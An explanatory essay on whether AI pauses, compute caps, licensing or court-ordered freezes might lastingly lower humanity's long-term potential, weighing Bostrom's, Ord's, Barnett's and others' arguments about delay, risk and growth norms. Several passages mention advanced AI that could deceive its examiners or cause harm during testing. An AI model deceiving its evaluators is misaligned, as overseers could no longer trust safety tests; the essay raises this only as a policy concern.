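# Effects of AI restrictions on long-run growth norms and humanity's long-term potential

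## What is the worry about restricting AI and humanity's long-term potential?

An AI restriction is any rule that slows, caps or forbids the development of advanced AI, whether for a few weeks or indefinitely. Most arguments about such rules concern the next few decades, and weigh the risk of accidents and attacks against lost medicines and income. Some critics worry about a longer-term effect on attitudes to growth. They reason that if AI becomes the main source of new technology and rising incomes, a society that stops AI has stopped most of its growth, and its members may come to believe that growth should be stopped. That belief could become a growth norm, meaning a widely shared attitude or rule about whether economic growth, new technology and larger populations are welcome. If a hostile norm lasted, people many centuries from now might be content with a far smaller civilisation than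 they could have built. These critics therefore think the precedent could do more harm than the delay, even if no disaster happened and perhaps without anyone noticing a loss.

### The kinds of restriction

People who talk about "pausing AI" often have different policies in mind. In 2023 Ben West of the Centre for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate on the subject. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a blogger's review of the debate, the participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause meant.

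A short pause lasts for a fixed time. The best-known request for one is the 2023 open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks, which asked AI companies to pause for six months. Nobody in West's debate defended that request. Companies would probably need more than six months to prepare for their next big model anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so developers might make one abrupt jump when it ended. Researchers call that stored-up jump a compute overhang, where "compute" means the computing power used to train a model.

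Other proposals tie the pause to a condition. In one version, developers keep building more advanced models until dangerous systems are close, because safety researchers learn most from advanced models. They then pause for as long as their lead over less careful rivals allows, so a two-year lead would allow a pause of just under two years. David Manheim, another participant, wanted an agency like the US Food and Drug Administration to examine new models, and a pause could last until the agency was running. The wording of the condition matters because a conditional pause is a ban in practice if nobody can meet the condition or tell whether anyone has met it.

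Rob Bensinger defended something like an open-ended ban in the debate. The case for it starts from the possibility that an advanced system could deceive its examiners or do harm during the examination, in which case no test is good enough. Such a ban also has to get stricter over time to keep the same effect, because training methods grow more efficient and chips get better. Astral Codex Ten expects that an ordinary laptop would eventually be enough to train a dangerous model. Regulators would then have to restrict ordinary computers or abandon the ban.

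A cap on computing power differs from these more in method than in duration. Governments would forbid training any model with more compute than some reference system used, and would enforce the limit by tracking high-performance chips. In 2023 the usual reference was GPT-4, then OpenAI's most advanced model. The ban would not cover smaller models or new uses of existing ones. It could last a year or forever.

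Licensing can become a ban without anyone voting for one if developers need permission and the regulator almost never grants it. Astral Codex Ten compares this to San Francisco housing, where building is legal but officials almost never approve it. Matthew Barnett, who opposed most forms of pause in the same debate, was still willing to consider a licensing system. Critics of delay therefore do not all object to the same restrictions, and an argument that works against an open-ended ban may have little force against a licensing system that works as intended.

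### What was on the table at the end of 2026

AI companies had already paused some work voluntarily for short periods. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 to do safety and security work. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, according to Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'*. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data.

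On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman went further in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing a conditional cap on capability instead of compute. Developers would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence (AI well beyond human ability) may become relative to people, raise those limits as safety methods improve, and show adequate safeguards before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman suggested tracking capability with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* reported that Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have also called for an international body that could slow development of the most advanced models.

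On the same day, 10 Downing Street published the British government's own plan, *We need to draw a line in the sand*. In it, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails: people could tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, independent experts could check their work, and AI would serve the public good. Burnham wants the G20 countries to sign it at their Manchester summit in late November 2027. None of the guardrails is a pause or a cap, though a strict reading of the first might rule out some systems.

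The most sweeping demand is in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), which that group and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division. Nagle's *Nonprofits Sue Five Frontier AI Companies to Freeze Development* reports that the plaintiffs want the court to bar the companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models, and to bar AI systems from directing AI research on their own. The plaintiffs rely heavily on warnings from the companies' executives, including the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei of a roughly 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". In Common Dreams' *Landmark Lawsuit Aims to Stop Big Tech’s Advanced, Unregulated, and ‘Insane’ AI*, Phil Aroneanu,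 who runs the Irreplaceable Education Fund, says the freeze should last until the technology is under control and Americans have a say in its future. This is nominally a conditional pause, but how far it differs from an open-ended ban depends on who decides whether the technology is under control.

American states have asked for narrower orders against OpenAI alone. Florida's attorney general wants a judge to stop the company from developing new models without outside oversight, and the motion was still pending in mid-November. Eight other states want to bar self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

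None of these includes the compute ceiling, which was central in 2023. The closest current proposal is a nationwide moratorium on new data centres, which some lawmakers have called for and which Reason (2026) describes as a measure to reduce strain on the electricity grid. Licensing is closer to what is now being proposed. Amodei called in November for a law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and oversight, and the burden of such a law could be light or very heavy depending on how regulators applied it.

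Washington had enacted none of this. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* noted that Congress had stopped short of regulating the technology, although the Democrats' win in the midterm elections may change that. President Donald Trump has dismissed international guardrails, writing in a post quoted by Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. At the end of 2026 the precedents were mostly brief, voluntary or still only requests, so the long-run worry is about what they might become.

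### What there is to lose

Long-term potential is the value of the best futures that civilisation could still reach, whether or not anyone is pursuing them now. A village next to an empty, fertile valley has more potential than the same village on bare rock, even if no one has ever planted anything there.

An existential catastrophe is an event that permanently destroys most of that potential, whether or not humanity goes extinct. Examples include an asteroid that killed everyone and a world dictatorship that could never fall and kept its subjects poor and frightened. A plague that killed half of humanity would be horrifying, but it would not meet the definition if the survivors could rebuild.

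Permanent stagnation is a future in which civilisation survives but never reaches the technology or size it could have reached. An example would be ten billion people living comfortably on Earth with the tools of 2026 until the ageing Sun makes the planet uninhabitable, in roughly a billion years. The philosopher Nick Bostrom counts permanent stagnation as one form of existential catastrophe. But if those people could change their minds in any century and start expanding, most of their potential would remain until their last chance had passed. For the precedent argument, this means that a dislike of growth destroys potential only if it endures or leads people to do something they cannot later undo.

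Two families of moral views differ sharply on whether the comfortable ten billion have lost anything. Total utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the largest sum of wellbeing, counting every being who ever lives. If a small world has ten billion people with a wellbeing of 8 each, and a large world has a trillion people with 5 each, the totals are 80 billion and 5 trillion. On this view, the large world is about sixty times better, even though each person in it is worse off.

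A person-affecting view holds that outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, often those alive now, so creating new happy people is not in itself a benefit. On this view, a couple who decide against having a child who would have been happy have deprived nobody. If the first ten billion people exist in both of the two worlds described earlier, moving to the large world takes them from 8 down to 5. The other 990 billion do not count as gaining, because they would never have existed without the move, so the small world is better. Some critics use the term "cosmic NIMBY", after "not in my back yard", for someone who favours a smaller future for roughly this reason, because a less crowded universe seems better for those already here.

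### Three ways to affect the far future

A restriction could postpone the far future, change the chance of reaching it, or change what people want from it. Writers on all sides tend to slide between these, so a rough formula may help. Let *V*(*T*) be the value of a full-sized future that begins at time *T*, let *p* be the probability that humanity keeps the ability to reach it, and let *w* be the share of that value that people with the ability choose to go after. Then, very roughly,

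expected value = *p* × *w* × *V*(*T*).

Postponement affects *T*, so the same future arrives later. Bostrom calls the value lost while reachable resources lie unused "astronomical waste."

Restricting AI could raise or lower *p*, the chance of reaching a large future. Supporters of restriction expect it to rise, because researchers would have more time to work on alignment, the problem of making an AI's goals match human preferences, and so reduce the risk of catastrophe from an unaligned AI. But a world without advanced AI faces other risks. Astral Codex Ten puts the chance that AI destroys the world at about 20 per cent, and the chance of death or steep decline within a century at more than 50 per cent if AI never comes, with engineered pandemics the most likely cause of death. The blogger does not conclude that all pauses are bad, since a short, careful one might lower the first risk without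 adding much to the second. A permanent pause, however, would lower *p* by removing the means of reaching a large future, even if people still wanted one.

The precedent argument concerns *w*. Suppose a ten-year ban ends on schedule and the AI that follows is safe. *T* is a decade later, and *p* may well have improved. But during the ban, voters may have come to see refusal as the normal response to any powerful technology, and they may then refuse the next one or refuse to let anyone settle beyond Earth. A ban could also drag on for generations and leave everyone impatient for growth. So evidence that pauses tend to outlast their purpose doesn't yet show that they turn people against growth.

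Suppose *p* is 0.80 and *w* is 0.60, so their product is 0.48. A restriction that raises *p* to 0.85 increases the product only if *w* stays above about 0.565. Both changes are hard to measure, and it is hard to say even what measuring the change in *w* would involve. The formula also assumes that value increases in proportion to the amount of future, which total utilitarians accept but many other people do not.

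### Who is arguing

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, is among the most persistent critics of delay. In the 2023 debate he warned that a pause might be hard to end. Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, is among those who have answered him. Nora Belrose also argued against pausing, mainly because she thought it would push research towards less careful people and places. Holly Elmore campaigned publicly for a halt and led protests outside Meta's San Francisco office, while Manheim argued for regulation and treaties. The heads of the big AI companies now want limits but also want to keep building. Trump's objection to guardrails is about staying ahead of China and has little to do with the far future.

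Manheim concluded after the 2023 debate that most of the disagreement was about predictions, chiefly how hard alignment will be, and very little was about values. That may be true of pauses in general, but it fits the precedent argument less well. Two people could agree on how far a rule about AI would spread to other technologies and still disagree about whether a small, contented civilisation has lost anything.

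## What does a delay cost if the future simply starts later?

Suppose an AI restriction lasts ten years, and its only effect is to make everything afterwards happen ten years later. The starting date, *T*, changes, but *p* (the chance of a large future) and *w* (how much of it people pursue) stay the same. Real restrictions would rarely be this simple, but the simple case shows how much of the long-run argument depends on delay itself and how much on side effects. Estimates of the loss from delay usually start from Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003).

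### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins with the fact that stars burn whether or not anybody uses their energy. A civilisation with good enough technology could use it to support people with worthwhile lives, so each year without one means fewer such lives. To estimate how many fewer, Bostrom supposes that the Virgo Supercluster, a large group of galaxies that includes our own, contains 10¹³ stars. He borrows an estimate that a computer built around a star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and assumes that simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third gives 10³⁸ simulated people at any one time. If each lives for about a century, a century's delay means 10³⁸ fewer lives, or very roughly 10²⁹ per second. Readers who doubt that a simulation could be a person can use Bostrom's other estimate, which assumes ten billion biological humans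 around each star and still comes to more than ten trillion potential lives lost per second of delay.

So far this looks like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. But a delay loses only a slice of the future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Bostrom says that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He gives the result without the working, which is short. Let the future last *L* years and be worth *v* in each of them. A delay of *D* years loses *Dv*. One percentage point of existential risk loses 0.01*Lv*. The two are equal when

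*D* = 0.01 × *L*.

Galaxies last for billions of years. If *L* is one billion, *D* is 10 million, and a longer future makes it longer still. (This treats the future as otherwise certain. If humanity had only a 50 per cent chance of getting there, the break-even delay would be nearly 20 million years, because a delay would cost nothing in the half of cases where the future never came.)

Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should put safety far ahead of speed, and sums up their duty as "Minimize existential risk!" The loss from delay is enormous in absolute terms but trivial next to the loss from failure. Later writers have focused so heavily on failure that, as the EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* notes, they typically use Bostrom's phrase "astronomical waste" for the loss from never expanding into space, though he coined it for the loss from expanding late.

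### How much disappears each year

Bostrom's figure of ten trillion lives a second is hard to interpret without a total to compare it with, so a proportion is more useful. In a February 2024 entry in *Matthew_Barnett's Quick takes* (2020), a running thread of short posts, Barnett asked why so few effective altruists (people who try to work out how to do the most good) wanted to speed up AI. Greenblatt replied that getting AI a year earlier would increase the cosmic resources available to us by about 1 part in 10 billion. Greenblatt argued that this direct effect is so small that anyone who cares mainly about the far future has to decide based on the indirect effects.

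Christiano (2013), in *Astronomical waste*, had reached the same figure as an upper limit, using only the age of the universe. As a rule of thumb, something that has existed for more than 10 billion years is unlikely to be losing much more than a ten-billionth of its value each year.

In *The Edges of Our Universe*, Ord (2021) calculates the loss from the geometry of the expanding universe. Because the expansion is accelerating, nothing leaving Earth today could ever reach galaxies beyond a certain distance, even at the speed of light. That limit is currently about 16.5 billion light years away, with around 20 billion galaxies inside it. Each year of delay shrinks this radius by one light year, measured in present-day distances, or 1 part in 16.5 billion. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the proportion of volume lost is three times as large, about 1 part in 5.5 billion (Ord gives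 about 1 in 5 billion). About three galaxies therefore pass permanently out of reach each year, but it would take 50 million years to lose 1 per cent of them and about a billion years to lose 20 per cent.

| Estimate | What shrinks | Loss per year | Delay as costly as one percentage point of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Years of use, out of a billion | 1 in 1 billion | 10 million years |
| Ord | Volume of space within reach | 1 in 5 billion | 50 million years |
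| Greenblatt, matching Christiano | Resources, judged by the universe's age | 1 in 10 billion | 100 million years |

The figures differ because Bostrom counts lost time, treating a year of unused starlight as gone, while Ord counts lost space. Christiano's limit would hold for the radius of the reachable universe, but Ord's figure for volume is twice that limit, which is about the error one should expect from a rule of thumb.

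Bostrom's figure is probably too high if the future is as long as physics allows. Ord notes that the smallest stars burn for trillions of years, and that starlight carries away less than 0.1 per cent of the stars' mass over their lifetimes. A civilisation that could extract energy from that mass, for instance by dropping matter into black holes, would therefore lose very little by letting the stars shine in the meantime. If the future lasts a trillion years, a one-year delay takes up only a trillionth of it, and the larger loss is the galaxies that move out of reach during the delay.

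Ord's figure depends on the standard account of dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion. If the acceleration eventually stopped, there might be no final limit on the galaxies we could reach. If it grew strong enough, the expansion could tear everything apart at some finite date, and a delay would lose us more. The figure is also for a delay in setting out, and nobody knows whether delaying AI by a year would delay the first intergalactic ships by a full year.

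None of this matters much for a ten-year restriction. By Ord's figure, it would put about 1 part in 500 million of the reachable universe out of reach. A total utilitarian should accept that loss in exchange for raising the chance of survival by 0.0000002 percentage points, a change far too small to detect. Delay alone is a very weak reason for a total utilitarian to oppose AI restrictions, and almost any effect on *p* or *w*, good or bad, would outweigh it.

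### Barnett's four assumptions

Barnett thinks this reasoning proves too much. In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, his essay for the 2023 debate, he says it depends on four assumptions, none of which he finds overwhelmingly compelling.

**Value increases in proportion to resources.** On this assumption, settling two equal galaxies is twice as good as settling one. Many people would say that the millionth galaxy adds less than the first. If they are right, delay loses even less compared with extinction. For example, if value grew only with the square root of resources, losing 1 part in 5 billion of the galaxies would lose about 1 part in 10 billion of the value, while extinction would still lose everything. But the comparison with people alive today would change. If extra galaxies soon stop adding much, the far future may not be vastly more important than eight billion present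 lives, and a delay that harms those people becomes harder to defend. Nick Beckstead adds, in *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, that the waste may lie in how good future lives are rather than how many there are. So someone who is indifferent to numbers could still think there is a great deal to lose.

Barnett rejects the view that existing people are replaceable. On that view, nothing would be lost if everyone died painlessly and a different civilisation immediately took over our work, and deaths during a delay matter only as a subtraction from a gigantic total. In a later essay, *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Barnett says he would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points. He would refuse a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion people whom AI might have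 saved would die in the meantime.

Counting only people alive now gives roughly the same answers. Cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points avoids 800 million expected deaths in a population of eight billion, compared with about 100 million deaths from losing a year of medical progress. A cut of one percentage point avoids 80 million, compared with the billion deaths Barnett attributes to delay. His figure looks high, since about 60 million people die each year from all causes and even excellent AI could not save all of them at once. But his refusal to accept the delay would still make sense if the figure were 250 million. It would stop making sense below 80 million, which isn't absurdly low if new treatments took most of the decade to reach patients.

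Giving present people some priority doesn't defeat Bostrom's argument, though. If 10²³ potential lives are at stake, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth 10²¹ of them. A billion deaths now would outweigh that only if each counted for more than a trillion future lives, or if we refused to add lives up this way. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes*, Shulman and Thornley argue that a democratic government cannot base policy on the far future because doing so would require extreme sacrifices from the present generation. They also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies a good deal of spending on preventing catastrophes, so supporters of caution need the huge estimates of future lives less than they may think. Bostrom has since written about how delay harms people alive now, and points out that everyone also dies if nobody builds advanced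 AI.

**Delay leaves the later civilisation just as good.** Barnett thinks the evidence for this claim is weak. If humanity waited a million years, he argues, cultural and biological evolution would change our descendants a great deal, and people who think human values are fragile enough for AI to ruin should worry that time could ruin them too. That seems right for a million years, but the argument is weaker for a ten-year delay, because most of the same people would still be alive at the end.

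But ten years may be enough, because the direct loss from delay is so small. If a ten-year restriction lowered *w* by one part in a million, the damage would be about 500 times that loss. If ten years of extra thought raised *w* by the same amount, the gain would be about 500 times the loss. Ord makes the hopeful version of this point when he says that a year's wait would be worth it for a 1 in 5 billion improvement in what our civilisation achieves in each galaxy. So the shortness of a decade on a cosmic scale is not a reason to dismiss the worry about growth norms, but that worry must be weighed against every other small effect on the future, including those that point the other way.

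**Later value counts in full.** Discounting means giving a benefit less weight the later it comes. If we discount at a rate *r* per year, then putting the future off by *D* years costs a share of about *rD*, provided that is small. One percentage point of risk is then worth a delay of

*D* = 0.01 / *r*.

At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, cutting existential risk by one percentage point justifies a delay of up to one year, and at 0.1 per cent, ten years. Getting Bostrom's 10 million years requires an annual rate of one in a billion. Bostrom says that his conclusion would survive some discounting, but this is true only at rates far lower than those economists normally use.

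This makes the fourth assumption matter more than the others, at least in comparing delay with risk. It is also probably the easiest to defend. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, someone living 10,000 years ago should have preferred a slightly better dinner to the existence of everyone alive today, which is hard to take seriously as a moral view. A better reason for discounting is that we are bad at predicting the far future. Barnett made this argument in 2026, asking why anyone would trust billion-year forecasts about AI when experts can't agree about housing policy over twenty years. The argument gives us reason to doubt that we can predictably affect the far future, through either safety research or growth norms, but not to think that happiness matters less because it comes later.

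### Does the end move too?

Bostrom's calculation also assumes that delay doesn't change the date the future ends, so starting ten years late makes the future ten years shorter. Ord's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) examines what happens if that date can move.

Humanity's quality of life over time can be drawn as a line on a graph that rises and stops when humanity ends. Advancing all kinds of progress by a year shifts the line one year to the left, so people at almost every date are better off than they would have been. This is the usual case for progress, but it leaves out whether humanity would also end a year earlier.

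Suppose quality of life is 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in five successive periods, for a total of 15. Advancing progress by one period means skipping the 1. If the end stays where it was, people gain a final period at 6, and the total rises to 20. If the end also comes one period sooner, they get only 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the total falls to 14. Ord compares this second case to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps getting better, because you reach the best songs sooner but hear one fewer. Delaying progress by one period means repeating the 1. The total then falls to 11 if the end is fixed, but rises to 16 if the end moves back by the same amount.

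Whether faster progress changes when humanity ends depends on what ends it. If the Sun burns out or an asteroid hits, the date doesn't depend on our progress, but if people invent something that kills everyone, inventing it earlier brings the end forward. Ord also counts running out of resources too soon, and slow decline through bureaucracy or decadence, as endings that progress can bring forward. He deliberately takes no position on which kind of ending is more likely, and says he finds the result troubling because he is an advocate of progress.

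Even a small chance that the end date is fixed can justify faster progress if the final years would be much better than the present ones. If they would be ten times as good, a 10 per cent chance is enough to break even, because speeding up progress by a year loses one present year for certain and has a one in ten chance of adding a final year worth ten. If they would be a thousand times as good, a 0.1 per cent chance would be enough. This partly restores the case for speed for people who expect a magnificent future. It doesn't overturn Bostrom's ranking, since even with a fixed end, the gain from one year is a tiny part of the future's total value.

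Ord's argument is about moving everything forward or back together. An AI restriction wouldn't do that, because philosophy, diplomacy and vaccine research would carry on, though perhaps more slowly without AI to help. Ord calls advancing some kinds of progress relative to others "differential progress", and thinks it could change how long humanity lasts as well as when things happen. Supporters of a pause can say they want exactly this, with safety research and institutions getting ahead of AI capability. Ord also says his argument doesn't challenge the claim that progress is better than stasis, so it is much less useful for defending a permanent restriction.

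### Does slower growth make survival more likely?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that slower technological progress is often not safer over the long run, although many people assume it must be because fewer dangerous inventions would appear each year.

Their basic tool is a hazard rate, the chance per year of an existential catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. Adding up the hazard over all future time gives the cumulative risk, *X*, and the probability that humanity never suffers such a catastrophe is *e*⁻ˣ. In the simplest version, the hazard in any year depends only on the technology people have then. A world that has nuclear weapons and no good way of preventing their use faces some risk every year, regardless of how much it invents. As Goff (2025) explains, this is a state risk, which applies for each unit of time spent at a given level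 of technology.

If all risk is state risk, faster growth means less time at every level, including the dangerous ones. Suppose humanity must get through a period when engineered plagues are possible but there are no reliable defences, with a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year. If this takes 100 years, the period adds 0.5 to *X*, and humanity has about a 61 per cent chance of surviving it. If growth is twice as fast and it takes 50 years, the chance is about 78 per cent. The danger arrives sooner, so people living now may face more of it, but it also ends sooner. A society that stopped growing in the middle of this period would face a hazard of 0.5 per cent a year indefinitely, and would have less than a 1 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years.

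For this to help, the hazard has to fall towards zero fast enough for *X* to be finite. Otherwise, catastrophe comes eventually at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer a reason to expect such a fall. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them, and they have more to lose if everything ends. According to its institute's summary, *Existential Risk and Growth* combines these effects into an "existential risk Kuznets curve", named after the economist Simon Kuznets. The hazard rises at first as technology becomes more dangerous, then falls as a wealthy society gives up more consumption for safety. With faster growth, the decline begins sooner.

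The optimistic result depends heavily on sensible policy. Carl Shulman, in a comment quoted under *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, criticised the 2020 version for treating safety policy as if the whole world made one collective decision about how to trade consumption against danger. Real governments and companies compete, and each may take a risk that falls mostly on others. Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow that bad enough policy failures can reverse their conclusion. It seems to me that the mathematics can't settle how bad those failures would have to be, and competition over AI is an obvious candidate for one that is bad enough.

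Another reader, commenting on *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, asked what would happen if growth stopped for a thousand years. On the state-risk model, the yearly hazard would stay the same. The reader's intuition was that it would drop almost to zero, because nobody would be inventing new dangers. This intuition is about transition risk, which comes with inventing a technology and goes away once the technology has settled in. Many people who fear AI think of it this way, since they expect the main danger to come when the first system more capable than humans appears.

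In a passage from newer work that *Strategy* (2026) quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that if faster growth only moves the same risky experiments to earlier dates, their cumulative risk doesn't change. Faster growth increases that risk if the hazard is convex in the rate of experimentation, which means that doubling the rate more than doubles the yearly danger. That could easily happen if researchers in a hurry had less time to learn from one experiment before starting the next.

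A toy case shows what follows. Let *g* be the number of risky discoveries per year. State risk is *s* per year, and transition risk is *kg*² per year. Making *N* discoveries takes *N*/*g* years, so the cumulative risk on the way is

*N* × (*s*/*g* + *kg*).

The first part shrinks with speed and the second grows. The total is lowest at *g* = √(*s*/*k*). With *s* at 0.1 per cent and *k* at 0.025 per cent, the safest pace is two discoveries a year, which gives an *X* of 0.10 over a hundred discoveries. Halving or doubling that pace raises *X* to 0.125. As long as there is any state risk, the safest pace is above zero.

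According to the abstract of the paper's December 2025 version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive "and may easily be high". Critics of restriction can fairly use this against permanent stagnation, but it is much less informative about a pause. Slowing AI development lowers risk if the current pace is already faster than the safest one, and the model can't be used to determine whether it is. The 2024 result also concerns growth across all sectors. A rule that slows AI and leaves other research alone could reduce the transition risk from AI, hold back tools for dealing with existing dangers, or both.

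### The risks of waiting

Manheim favours regulation but warns his own side about what he calls the *Safe Stasis Fallacy*. He takes the idea from Lewis Anslow, who objected to people treating technological stagnation as safer than acceleration. Manheim argues that society would keep changing even if technology were frozen. Where opponents of nuclear power stopped reactors, demand for electricity kept growing and utilities burned more coal, which the opponents had not intended. A halt to AI would leave today's systems in use, so disinformation and pressure on jobs would continue, without the productivity gains that might have paid for helping the people affected. Manheim thinks that stopping and continuing are both risky and that people need to compare the risks, but he doesn't conclude that stopping is wrong.

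War and pandemics are the main risks on the other side of the comparison, and nature adds little. Ord puts the natural risk of extinction below 1 in 1,000 per century, given that humans have survived about 2,000 centuries. Risks that people create are probably much larger, though nobody knows their size. Suppose that, leaving AI aside, they amount to a 5 per cent chance of existential catastrophe per century, or about 0.05 percentage points a year. A ten-year pause would then coincide with half a percentage point of risk, which is about 2.5 million times the loss from galaxies moving out of reach. Astral Codex Ten's much gloomier figure for a century without AI works out at about 0.7 per cent a year, although it includes declines that might not be permanent.

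The world would face war and pandemics during those ten years even if AI development continued, so the pause doesn't cause all of this risk. A delay adds to the total only if advanced AI would have reduced the other dangers, for example by speeding up vaccines, because the pause then keeps humanity in a risky state for longer. If AI mainly helped people design pathogens, the same delay would reduce the danger. So a supporter of a ten-year pause doesn't always have to show that it cuts AI risk by more than half a percentage point. They would have to if they believed that safe AI would quickly end all the other risks, and quite a few people on both sides believe something like this.

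Barnett points out that if a restriction lasted for enough centuries, other threats to humanity would become significant, and some outside shock might eventually kill everyone in a world that had given up AI to be safe. He doesn't find this scenario particularly plausible, partly because it would require an indefinite ban to hold.

### If risk never falls very low

Bostrom's claims about billions of years all assume that humanity has a decent chance of lasting that long. In a paper that Harris (2023) describes in *Summary*, the philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption, and with it the claim that even a small reduction in existential risk has astronomical value.

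In the simplest case, each century carries the same risk, *r*, and each century that humanity survives is worth the same amount. The expected number of further centuries is then (1 − *r*)/*r*. At 20 per cent a century, which is not an unusual estimate among people who worry about such risks, that is four. Removing all the risk from the present century would add one more, because the risk would return to 20 per cent in the next. Cutting this century's risk by one percentage point would add five years, whereas Bostrom's figure for the same cut was over 10 million years.

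This is rather surprising, since a higher risk would seem to make reducing it more important. A higher risk does make the danger more urgent, but it also means there is less future to save. People who stress the dangers of this century often forget to apply the same pessimism to later ones.

For the expected future to be a billion years, the risk has to fall to about 1 in 10 million per century and stay there. If it is 20 per cent this century and falls to that level afterwards, cutting this century's risk by one percentage point is again worth about 10 million years, and Bostrom's argument works. Philosophers call the present a "time of perils" on this view. There are reasons to think the risk could fall. Ord suggests that a civilisation spread over many stars would be much harder to destroy, because one disaster could not reach all of it, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect richer societies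 to spend more on safety. But the risk would have to fall by a factor of two million. If it fell only to 1 in 1,000 per century, which most people would consider very safe, the expected future would be only about 100,000 years.

Thorstad's challenge weakens the far-future case for an AI restriction, because avoiding a percentage point of risk today may give humanity only a few more years. It also weakens the far-future case against a restriction, because a dislike of growth can deprive humanity of a future across the galaxy only if humanity would otherwise survive long enough to build it. If the risk is 20 per cent a century, humanity probably would not last long enough to leave the solar system.

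## Could a temporary pause on AI become permanent?

Delay by itself reduces the value of the far future very little, so a ten-year restriction matters to the long-run argument mainly if it lasts longer than ten years. Barnett argued in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* that it might, and that people who campaign for a short pause could get something close to a ban.

### Barnett's estimate

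In 2023 Barnett put the chance of an indefinite pause at between 10 and 50 per cent. He meant legal restrictions that delay the spread of advanced AI by more than ten years and have no fixed, predictable end date. He defined advanced AI as AI that can do nearly all human intellectual work for less than $25 an hour.

This definition covers much more than a permanent ban. It would include a restriction that lasted from 2030 to 2045 and then collapsed. Barnett treats the possibility that nobody ever builds advanced AI as a separate and less plausible scenario, so his estimate is not the chance that humanity gives up AI for good.

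Barnett imagined three ways AI development could be stopped. Governments could ban AI outright because people feared it in general, as many now fear human cloning. They could impose a temporary pause and then extend it. Or they could leave AI legal but make the rules so strict that nobody could build it. Only the second starts with a temporary pause, and he gives no separate figure for how often such a pause would outlast its term.

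### Why a pause might not end

Barnett's main reason was that nobody knows how to prove an AI system safe if it might be deceiving its examiners. He doubted that developers could meet a strict standard of proof in six months without a breakthrough in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. He thought it might take them decades or even centuries.

The argument depends on how strict the safety standard is. Regulators let airliners fly because crashes are rare enough, not because anyone has proved they can't happen. One reader of the essay commented that a pause of several decades would be worthwhile even if it gave only a 20 per cent chance of becoming 80 per cent sure of safety. A regulator could meet that standard much sooner than one requiring proof of safety. But some supporters of a moratorium want a strict standard. Another participant replied that restrictions should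 stay forever on any system that isn't more or less provably safe, and under that rule Barnett's prediction looks right.

The prospect of a compute overhang also makes a pause harder to lift. Barnett says the price of computation has halved roughly every two to three years since 1945. If it halves every two and a half years and the pause doesn't cover chips, the same budget buys about 1.7 times as much computing after two years, 16 times after ten and 256 times after twenty. Officials would expect a sudden jump in the computing used for AI when the pause ended, and each year of waiting would give them more reason to keep waiting. They could raise a cap in steps, but Barnett thinks a very slow release would have much the same effect as an indefinite pause.

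The people who ask for a pause don't get to decide when it ends. Workers who fear for their jobs, or voters who like things as they are, might defend it long after safety researchers have got what they wanted from it.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) suggests that ordinary procrastination could also make a pause permanent. People discount the next few minutes much more steeply than the distant future (hyperbolic discounting), so someone who has resolved to go swimming may still refuse to get into cold water. The people in charge of launching an AI might likewise postpone the launch on the agreed date, and again on the next one. Even people with consistent preferences could keep delaying. If those with influence are always fairly young and healthy, they may reasonably prefer to wait a few decades for a safer launch, and by then another group with its own reasons for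 waiting will have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent this in most cases, but not where a single developer or an international body controls the timing.

### What has happened since the estimate

No government had imposed a restriction of this kind by the end of 2026. That isn't much evidence against Barnett, who gave no deadline. He also predicted that people would demand stricter rules as AI improved, and they have. In 2023 his main example of someone who wanted an indefinite pause was Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares call for a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Their proposed treaty would have unlimited duration, although Bostrom notes that even they seem to want superintelligence eventually. OpenAI's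 proposed limits and the lawsuit seeking a freeze on new models show that demands for restriction now come from well beyond Yudkowsky's circle.

AI is also much closer to Barnett's definition than it was in 2023. To prevent advanced AI, governments would have to restrict it soon. If they waited, they would have to take away something people already relied on. This seems harder than banning something nobody has yet, though Germany did shut down working nuclear reactors.

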